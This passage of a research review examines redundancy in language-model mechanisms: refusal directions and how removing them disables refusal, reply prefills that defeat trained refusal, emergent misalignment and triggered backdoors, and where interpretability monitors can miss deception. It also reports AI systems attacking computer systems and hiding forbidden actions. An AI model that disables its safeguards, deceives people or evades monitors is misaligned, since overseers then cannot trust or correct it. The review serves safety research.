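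Artificially raising the dormant features in Gemma made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. These features can therefore affect refusal, but this doesn't establish that they sustained refusal when the active features were gone.

### Cones of refusal directions

A second direction that controls refusal might seem better evidence of redundancy. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. They optimized each direction so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

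They then searched for groups of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone:

R = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is above 0}

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, particularly in smaller models.

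Each of the infinitely many directions in a cone counts as a refusal direction partly because removing it stops refusal. If b₁ and b₂ were alternative routes to refusal, removing b₁ alone would not stop it, because b₂ would still produce it. The perpendicular directions in a cone are therefore candidates for disjoint blocking sets. Extra dimensions in a cone add places where refusal can fail without making it more robust.

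### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, removing v from the stream x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

This holds only at the point of removal. A neuron in a later layer might read v and write r, so removing v early would also weaken r later. Wollschläger and colleagues saw such an effect in Gemma 2 2B when they ran it on 128 harmful instructions. They tested the difference-in-means direction and a second refusal direction perpendicular to it, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

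They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer l in the range studied,

cos(xₗ, λ) = cos(xₗ with μ removed, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The cosine measures how closely the activations point along a direction, and "removed" means removed at every layer so far. Removing either direction must not change how strongly the model represents the other. In practice they added a penalty for such changes to the search, so the directions they found are only approximately independent.

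The condition rules out a chain in which one direction produces the other. It also rules out a suppressed backup, so a search that penalises every change will tend to miss preemption. The condition doesn't specify how later layers combine the two signals in the remaining pairs, so two independent directions could feed either an AND gate or an OR gate.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Removing any one of them stopped refusal more often than removing a random direction, although the effect declined with each new direction found. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together stopped refusal more often than removing one, and removing four or more stopped it more often than removing the difference-in-means direction. The researchers take this as evidence that distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

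The single removals again identify blocking sets. The joint removals are harder to interpret because the average success rate could rise for two reasons. Different directions might be necessary on different prompts, so removing more of them covers more prompts. Or some refusals might survive each single removal and stop only when several directions are gone. Only refusals of this second kind would be redundant, and a researcher would need the results for each prompt to find them. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

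### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of declined request, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

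Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The one for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave different results. The table shows how many refusals of harmful prompts turned into answers. The mixed direction comes from prompts sampled across all 11 categories.

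| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category's direction | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0% to 14.1% |
| Mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The second row is evidence against refusal being redundant, even though the first row shows that it usually survives the loss of any one category's direction. A single direction is a blocking set for most of these refusals, so they have no sufficient set without it. The categories' directions are probably imperfect estimates of something shared, mixed with features specific to each category. In support of this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features common to many categories and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few.

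The strength of the individual directions is uncertain. Joad and colleagues write that removing the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety-related refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals of unanswerable or incomplete requests. In the pooled test that the table is based on, however, the same direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into answers.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found a clearer separation between two categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The model at first refused every harmful request and every question about itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt. Removing 250 features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Removing 250 features associated with questions about itself reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, but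 the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

These are different parts that handle different inputs, so neither set is a backup for the other. A circuit found using harmful requests would reveal little about why the model protects its system prompt. The drop in refusals overstates the effect on questions about the model, because most of the lost refusals became evasive replies and outright answers rose only from 0% to 10%. The test also used only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

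Khindkar and Povarova argue that the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits, because their features matter at different depths. But the circuits may meet near the end of the network, since they also found that removing the harm-related features at layer 31 made the model more willing to answer questions about itself, possibly because late layers produce the wording for both kinds of refusal.

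### Judging harm and refusing

A model might have separate representations because it handles different requests differently, or because refusal takes more than one step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give evidence for separate steps. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template, clustered by whether the model would refuse. At that later token, harmful requests that the model would accept therefore clustered with the harmless requests it would accept.

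To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of the request. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act at a shallow level, by producing words typical of refusal.

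On the simplest reading, the model first registers harm and then refuses, so a failure at either step could prevent refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some attack prompts suppress the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. This fits that reading, because the model can detect harm and still not refuse if the second step fails. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make refusal more robust.

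*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a drawback of measuring harmfulness at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, that token explained how strongly a prompt activated the harm direction. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts because the two sets end differently. This could affect the clustering results. It is less likely to explain the experiment with the added question, because a direction that encoded only the final token would probably not change the model's judgement of harm.

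### A model that refuses without its refusal directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, noticed that several directions affect refusal in ordinary models, but removing one is enough to disable it. They measured harmful compliance, the share of 200 harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. Removing one direction from ordinary Llama3-8B raised this share from 2.5% to 92% or 93%, depending on how they computed the direction. In three other ordinary models, it rose to between 44% and 93%. They call such models "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance.

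They tried to build redundancy in by training. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using Wollschläger and colleagues' method.
2. On harmful prompts, remove every direction found so far. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

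After ten rounds there are ten directions. For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained another copy of Llama3-8B the same way, except that step 2 removed only the newest direction, so that model could rely on earlier ones again.

| Llama3-8B after training | All earlier directions removed | Only the newest removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that reduce harmless compliance below 80% when added | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
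| Directions that reduce it below 10% when added | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmful compliance with no direction removed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |

Several directions can induce refusal in both models, but removing them affects the two models very differently, so inducing refusal is no evidence of redundancy. Suppose a model refuses when u + v ≥ 1, where u and v are the strengths of two directions. On a harmless prompt both are 0, so adding 1 along either direction produces a refusal. If a harmful prompt sets both to 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the model refuses, but removing either direction leaves 0.6 and the refusal stops. If the prompt sets both to 1.2, either direction is enough alone. Adding a direction gives the same result in both cases because it tests how later layers respond to a strong signal, without measuring how strong the signals are on harmful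 prompts.

In the comparison model, harmful compliance rose steadily as Coalson and Hong removed more directions, so there may be some redundancy among the ten. Together, though, the ten are a blocking set on 97% of the prompts, because nothing outside them was enough to sustain refusal there. That figure comes from a specially trained model, not an ordinary one. In ordinary Llama3-8B, removing a single direction damaged refusal almost as much.

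The model trained with all earlier directions removed still refuses almost every harmful prompt without any of the ten, so it must have a sufficient set outside them. This is the strongest evidence of redundancy in these refusal studies, but it is incomplete. To show that there are two disjoint sufficient sets, researchers would also have to find the still-unknown mechanism outside the ten directions, disable it, and check that the ten can sustain refusal without it.

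So we can't locate this model's refusal from the ten directions, even though Coalson and Hong found each one with a method designed to locate it. The first five are clearly active on harmful prompts, with average cosines of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. They may well contribute to refusal, but the model can refuse without them. The last five are barely active. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds led the model to encode refusal in a non-linear way that a search for directions can't detect.

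Training had rewarded Llama3-8B for refusing with known directions removed, so checking that it still refuses without them is a fairly easy test. A harder test is to compute a new direction from the trained model and remove that. Removing the new difference-in-means direction led to 0% harmful compliance, and removing the new gradient-based one led to 17%. In the three other models tested, the rate was at most 1.5% for either direction. No direction that these methods found was a blocking set for most prompts, but the gradient-based direction in Llama3-8B was one for about a sixth of them.

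The training also helped against prompt-based attacks. Across five models and six kinds of attack, average harmful compliance was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences, although the difference from the best of these was not statistically significant. Attack prompts weakened the first five directions in Llama3-8B by 10% to 58%, and no attack suppressed them all. The trained models also withstood the ablation of safety-related neurons better than ordinary models.

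Redundant routes can still share a weakness. In tests that began the model's reply with words of agreement, the trained Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Removing one direction may leave the other mechanisms working, but all of them may still depend on the model starting its own reply.

### Emergent misalignment

Unlike refusal, emergent misalignment is an unwanted behaviour, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to code.

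Emergent misalignment seems to depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in Qwen2.5-14B with only nine small adapters, which are trainable additions to a fixed model. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a misaligned model. Removing this direction also suppressed misalignment in models they had fine-tuned with larger adapters and on different data. The direction is therefore close to a one-member blocking set shared by different fine-tuned models.

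The nine adapters upstream were more varied. Six contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed only to bad answers in the fine-tuning domain. As with refusal, several components write to the stream, and a single direction can be a bottleneck for the broad behaviour. Removing that direction does not necessarily remove the bad answers in the original domain. The same group later showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can also learn to misbehave only in that domain when training penalises changes to its behaviour elsewhere, and that this narrow solution has its own linear representation.

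In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and identified a group of features that they call "misaligned personas". A feature associated with toxic characters controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. These features may not be independent routes to misalignment, for the same reason that several refusal directions may not be independent routes to refusal. The test is whether the other features still produce misalignment after the toxic one is removed.

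Removing directions *during* training can also have opposite effects on the two behaviours. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) removed directions for unwanted concepts while fine-tuning models on data that normally causes emergent misalignment, and misaligned answers became about ten times rarer. Coalson and Hong also trained with directions removed, but their models rebuilt refusal elsewhere. The difference probably comes from what the training rewarded. Coalson and Hong rewarded refusal itself, so training pushed the model to produce it another way. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards only the code, so a model that has lost its easiest route to broad misalignment is under little pressure to develop another.

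### When redundancy is unwanted

Suppose a behaviour has k separate routes, and someone trying to disable it finds and removes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of disabling the behaviour completely is pᵏ. With p = 0.9, this is 90% for one route and 59% for five. Extra routes therefore protect the model when an attacker is trying to disable refusal, but make it harder to repair when a developer is trying to remove misalignment.

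Coalson and Hong's result would be alarming if the behaviour were deception instead of refusal. Developers could identify ten directions, confirm that several of them induce deception, remove all ten and find the model almost as deceptive as before. They would at least see that the removal had failed. A route that stays inactive during testing would be worse, because the tests would not reveal it. Betley and colleagues trained some models to be misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. If developers removed a direction from such a model and tested it without the trigger, they would see no misbehaviour whether or not the removal had worked.

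## Which interpretability claims survive redundancy

The claim that a set of components S is "the mechanism of deception" can mean at least six different things, and redundancy is a much bigger problem for some of them than for others. A developer might make this claim after adding a direction to a model and finding that it starts to deceive users, or after removing ten directions in the hope that it can no longer deceive them.

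| Claim | In terms of sets | What defeats it | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S can produce the behaviour | S is a sufficient set | No form of redundancy | Ablate everything outside S |
| S produced it on this input | S is sufficient and was active in the same way in the intact run | Preemption | Run S alone and compare its activations with the intact run |
| Disabling S stops it | S is a blocking set | A second active route, a backup, or another route on other inputs | Ablate S and let the rest of the network respond |
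| S is the only mechanism | S is the only minimal sufficient set | Any second route, even one that shares components with S | Show that S works alone and that ablating any one member stops the behaviour |
| The model has no mechanism left | No set is sufficient on any input | Any route that the tests did not activate | Prove a bound that covers every route and input |
| Watching S will reveal it | S shares a component with every sufficient set, and its activity is recognisable | Another route on other inputs, or a backup outside S | Patch S from inputs without the behaviour, then count missed cases on new kinds of input |

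Each entry is relative to a set of prompts, a method of ablation and a scoring rule.

### What a set can do and what it did

S is sufficient for refusal if it can produce refusal on its own. A second route to refusal can't make a claim of sufficiency false, because the test ablates everything outside S. The main risk is that the ablation itself creates the result, as may have happened with the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small. The claim is therefore more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation.

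The claim that S *produced* a particular refusal adds that S did the same thing in the intact run as it does when run alone. In the refusal network with a suppressed route, {C,D} is sufficient, but A and B preempted it by producing the refusal and holding D at 0. A researcher can detect this by recording activations during the sufficiency test and comparing them with the intact run. D rises from 0 to 1 when C and D run alone, whereas A and B keep their original values when they run alone.

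*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a similar distinction. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The route {C,D} meets only the behavioural standard.

In a real model, a component's activity before and after an ablation may match only partly. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small already contributed to the answer before researchers removed the name movers, but less than their later activity suggests. Rescaling also shifts activations slightly after any ablation, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a mismatch must be to count.

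Symmetric overdetermination doesn't defeat the claim that a route produced the refusal. If both routes, {A,B} and {C,D}, were fully active, each produced it, and the only mistake would be to call either one *the* cause.

### What a successful edit shows about location

To support a claim about where a behaviour is located in a model, researchers often choose a place with a heuristic, edit the activations there, and, if the behaviour changes as expected, treat this as evidence that the place is responsible for it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined how strong this evidence is by repeating an earlier experiment on truthfulness.

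The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The earlier study had trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. It selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to each head's output. The vector pointed from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. The model's answers became more truthful and remained informative.

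Wang and Veitch added a control by making the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

However, the probes and the edits both came from statistics of the same activations, so a head with a poor probe might also have received a poor edit. To remove this bias, the researchers looked for the *best* edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, but training could change only an addition to the residual stream at each layer:

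x′ = x + (a · o) Σ Wₕbₕ

Here x is the stream after the layer's attention, o is a single vector containing the outputs of all the layer's heads, and Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training determines a, which controls the strength of the edit, and bₕ, which controls what the edit writes through head h. To confine the edit to certain heads, the researchers set bₕ to zero for all the others.

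Wang and Veitch scored answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. With every head available, training achieved a nearly perfect balance of the two. Editing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well, but so, often, did editing 16 random heads, even though the same random heads had seemed useless before. They then tried editing single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five matched the best results, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

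Each single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength, a · o, depends on the outputs of every head in the layer, so the edit is less local than it sounds. This doesn't make the original inference valid, because the strength of the edits to the 16 selected heads was set the same way.

The results also don't show that the model has five mechanisms for truthfulness. Training changed what the edited heads write, so the experiment shows how later layers respond to the new content, not what the heads normally contribute. For the same reason, Wang and Veitch's most limited conclusion, that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable, is too strong. Successful edits, whether to the 16 heads or elsewhere, can't establish whether those heads normally produce truthful answers. A more direct test would be to ablate the 16 heads and compare the loss of truthfulness with the loss from ablating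 random heads. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, so the probes may have found something about the knowledge stored in the model.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found a gap between locating information and editing it. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the probability returned.

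They also used an editing method called ROME to rewrite one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for this method, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

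Part of the explanation may be that editing success varied too little for tracing to predict much of it. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the editing problem. In the one most similar to causal tracing, the tracing effect was related to editing success, though the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

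A successful edit shows that a causal path runs from the edited location to the output, and that edits there can control the behaviour. That is enough for a developer who wants to steer a model or correct a fact, but it does not show which components produced the behaviour before the edit. A failed edit can be more informative about a location if researchers searched thoroughly for the best edit, because the failure suggests that no edit there can control the behaviour.

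### Stopping the behaviour

Researchers can test directly whether disabling S stops a behaviour. If they ablate S and leave the rest of the network free to respond, any other active route or backup can still produce the behaviour. The result therefore accounts for redundancy on the inputs tested.

Evidence that a component contributes to a behaviour does not show that the behaviour requires it. The name movers in GPT-2 small help to produce the right name, but removing them had little effect. Even a direct test of whether a component is necessary may not carry over to other inputs. In Gemma-2-9B, after features associated with harmful requests were removed, the model still refused every question about itself. A claim of necessity also applies only to the model's present weights, since training can build a new route to the behaviour, as Coalson and Hong's did.

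A good test therefore uses varied prompts, compares S with random sets of the same size, and checks that the model still answers ordinary questions sensibly.

### When a set is the only mechanism

A set of components S is the only mechanism if it is the only minimal sufficient set. Proving this for a single prompt in a monotonic network doesn't require searching through every other set of components.

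Suppose that a set of components S is sufficient for a behaviour and that ablating any one member of S stops it. Every sufficient set must then include every member of S, so S is the only minimal sufficient set. The reverse also holds, because if S is the only minimal sufficient set, ablating any member leaves no sufficient set intact. If S has ten components, researchers can therefore test whether it is the only minimal sufficient set with 11 tests, one with S alone and ten single ablations in the full model.

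The standard is strict enough that a circuit fails if even one of its heads has a duplicate elsewhere. In the four-component network, {A,B} fails because ablating A changes nothing. The shortcut also depends on monotonicity, which the XOR network lacks. There, v₁ to v₅ would pass the test as the only mechanism, although v₁ alone is enough.

Researchers who can't meet this standard can often defend a weaker claim. If ablating all of S stops the behaviour, they can claim that no mechanism entirely outside S produces it. Another weaker claim is that S is complete, although a complete set may contain several mechanisms.

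Whether a behaviour depends on a single mechanism also depends on which components are examined. Removing a refusal direction can stop a model from refusing, even when removing any one of the attention heads that write to it would not.

### Why claims of absence are the hardest

After removing an unwanted behaviour, a developer may want to claim that the model no longer has any mechanism for it. One working example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. To show that none exists, the developer has to rule out every sufficient set on every input, including sets that nobody has searched for. If fₚ(X) is the result for input p when only the components in X are intact, the claim is that

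fₚ(X) = 0 for every p and every X

In a monotonic network, one run per input would be enough. If the full model doesn't show the behaviour on that input, no part of it can. But monotonicity is a particularly risky assumption here, because safety training might leave an unwanted mechanism in place and add another that suppresses it. Suppose that U produces deceptive answers unless H suppresses it:

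deception = U ∧ ¬H

Suppose a model has a component U that is sufficient by itself to produce deception, but the full model never deceives anyone while another component, H, is active. Anything that disables H brings the deception back. Tests of the intact model can't distinguish this case from one where U is gone, so the developer also has to test ablated versions of the model, and the number of possible versions doubles with each additional component.

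Testing enough inputs is just as difficult. If a behaviour doesn't appear in N randomly chosen prompts, its rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 3,000 prompts without a case, this limit is 0.1%, so a model that handles a million similar prompts a day could still show the behaviour up to 1,000 times daily. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it is little evidence against a route that needs an unusual trigger.

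Failing to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that none exists, because every search method misses some mechanisms. Agreement between analyses, which Mahale's filing criterion measures, does not help if they all miss the same one.

A proof could avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on finding each route. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation of a model into a program that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over a range of inputs. For an unwanted behaviour, researchers would look for an upper bound on its rate instead.

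Redundancy can't make a proven limit on a model's behaviour false, because a valid proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of the model could do. Overlooking a backup mechanism only makes the limit less useful. Researchers can get a tight limit by running the model on every input, but this takes far too much computation when there are many inputs. A good explanation of how the model works allows a limit that is nearly as tight with much less computation. Nobody yet knows how to scale this method to much larger models and still get informative limits.

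The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk instead of proving a limit on it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

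Because the estimate would come from the learned algorithm itself, it could cover failures too rare to appear in any sample. This makes it a more promising basis than testing for claims that a behaviour is absent. But it would not give the guarantee of a worst-case proof, and it could be too low if it left out a suppressed route. Winer presents the plan as a hope that still depends on several technical advances.

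### Where to put a monitor

A monitor only has to detect a behaviour when it occurs, not prevent it. The monitored set must therefore include at least one component from every sufficient set the model might use. In a monotonic network, any set that meets this condition is a blocking set.

In the four-component network, a monitor on {A,B} covers one complete route but misses a refusal produced by C and D. A monitor on {A,C} can catch both because it includes one component from each route. A circuit that is sufficient to produce a behaviour can therefore be the wrong place to monitor it.

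Patching can show whether a set carries a signal that a monitor could use. Suppose researchers overwrite the activations of S with values from an input on which the model complied, and the refusal stops. Those activations must have differed between the two inputs, because identical values would have changed nothing. Zero ablation doesn't support this inference. Yavuz's resampling control showed that setting neurons to zero can change a model's behaviour even when their activations barely vary between inputs, so monitoring them would reveal almost nothing.

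The monitor also has to be able to detect the difference, which might take a different form on each route. The same components might also be active for harmless reasons. Researchers therefore need to count missed cases and false alarms, especially on kinds of input they did not use to build the monitor. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness through a few heads would require evidence that those heads are unique, or at least necessary.

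Researchers can avoid choosing among the heads by reading the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are added together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for this from two copies of a language model. One copy translates an activation from the stream into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. The researchers trained both copies together to make the reconstruction accurate.

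They used the tool in an audit before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they supported these findings with independent methods.

Such a tool can report information without identifying which head wrote it, so it should cope better with interchangeable heads than a monitor on a particular circuit. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the model may be deceiving someone even if the description doesn't mention deception.

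### Does redundancy limit mechanistic explanation itself?

Some researchers think redundancy exposes a deeper problem than a lack of good tests. *Management of Substrate Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, criticises what it calls the causal-mechanistic paradigm, which tries to explain and predict a model's behaviour by breaking it into causal parts. According to the series, this approach relies on the implicit assumptions that the structure of networks will remain stable as they become more capable and that it will still be relevant to predicting what they do.

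The series supports its doubts by citing the Hydra effect and evidence that a model's activations can change enough to evade monitors while its harmful behaviour stays the same. It describes these findings as multiple realizability of neural computations and argues that they suggest broader limits on how much causal-mechanistic explanation can do for safety.

Redundancy does weaken some interpretability claims. The Hydra effect shows that a component's contribution in the intact model is a poor guide to what will happen when it is removed. If the same behaviour can occur with many patterns of activation, a monitor's success on known patterns is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Both problems limit how sure a developer can be that a behaviour is gone or that a monitor will catch it.

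Findings of redundancy don't show that explanation by causal parts fails. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect through interventions that also showed which layers compensated and by how much. The formula (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D) is itself a causal-mechanistic explanation of a redundant behaviour. The Hydra effect probably isn't always multiple realization either, since some of the compensation is only components opposing the output less, and some backups may be near-copies of the original component.

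The conclusion would be more plausible if a behaviour had so many realizers that no useful explanation could cover them all, as Fodor suspected of mental states. Coalson and Hong's specially trained model gives this possibility some support, since it kept refusing without ten of its refusal directions. Ordinary chat models are evidence against it, since removing one direction often stopped most refusals. How many realizers a model has for a behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

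The series also considers future changes that could make today's explanations obsolete, including new architectures, new tools that unlock a model's abilities, and AI systems that modify themselves. This is a separate argument, because redundancy inside a fixed network is not evidence that its architecture will change. The series acknowledges that much of its concern applies to AI safety in general, not only to interpretability.

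### Better experiments

A more optimistic response is that researchers have been asking vague questions and using weak tests. Wang and Veitch think that precise, falsifiable claims and clear standards of evidence would prevent the kind of failure they found. On this view, a hypothesis like "truthfulness is located in these heads" should be replaced with one that an experiment can refute, such as "ablating these heads makes the model less truthful on these questions."

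This response works well for claims about particular sets, which researchers can already test, for example by freezing a suspected backup. It works less well for claims of absence, because a better intervention still needs a target, and Adolfi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any general method could search all the possible targets in a large network. Wang and Veitch aim only to prevent a bad inference.

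### Judging explanations by several virtues

Philosophers ask what makes one explanation better than another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with two studies of the same algorithmic task that gave incompatible but seemingly valid explanations of the same model. They propose comparing such explanations by virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, including accuracy on existing data, success on new data, simplicity, and the ability to explain several things together.

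They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity.

The formula shows why the choice of data matters when components are redundant. Let E₁ be the explanation that only {A,B} produces refusal, and E₂ the explanation that either {A,B} or {C,D} can produce it. Both predict refusal when all four components are intact and active, so ordinary prompts can't distinguish them. The penalty for complexity then favours E₁, even though E₁ is wrong.

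Suppose a researcher ablates A and the model still refuses. If this result has a probability of 0.1 under E₁ and 0.9 under E₂, it raises E₂'s log-likelihood relative to E₁'s by log 9, or about 2.2. If the second route adds 10 to E₂'s complexity, five such results on different prompts make E₂ the better explanation. Preferring the simpler explanation is therefore reasonable as long as the data include ablations that could expose a second route.

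Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations as falsifiable but weak at unifying different findings. Researchers usually study each circuit separately and have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Such principles could help with redundancy by showing which kinds of behaviour tend to have backups, and therefore where a single circuit is least likely to fully explain the behaviour.

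The best explanation also depends on its purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in their other paper. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe requires a more precise explanation than steering it roughly. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the related view that researchers should combine several models of a system that serve different aims.

Williams and colleagues also recommend studying behaviour carefully, for example by mapping unexpected results in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms can behave differently there. This could help reveal redundancy before anyone has located the components. If some refusals fail under one kind of attack and others under another, the model may have two routes to refusal that work differently.

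Pluralism lets researchers choose which components to study, but it doesn't make every claim about those components depend on the researchers' purposes. Once the components, prompts, ablation and scoring rule are fixed, S either is a blocking set or isn't, and researchers with different aims should get the same answer.

### From full explanation to practical monitors

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have turned to more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considered directly important for making advanced AI go well. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now focuses on work that could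 improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it is doing. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to investigate why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this.

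The shift from seeking full causal-mechanistic explanations to building monitors does not show that such explanations are impossible in principle. The difficulty of reaching a full account is some evidence that the project is impractical for now, but the other reasons for the shift concern what safety work needs most urgently. A team could believe that a full explanation is possible and still build monitors first.

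The distinction between sufficient and blocking sets gives another reason to use interpretability tools for monitoring. A full explanation of a redundant behaviour has to identify every route, while a monitor needs only a place where every route leaves a recognisable trace. Developers can also measure how often a monitor misses known cases without first working out which circuit is responsible, but they can't measure this way how often it would miss a route that none of their test cases used. Lindsey reports that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
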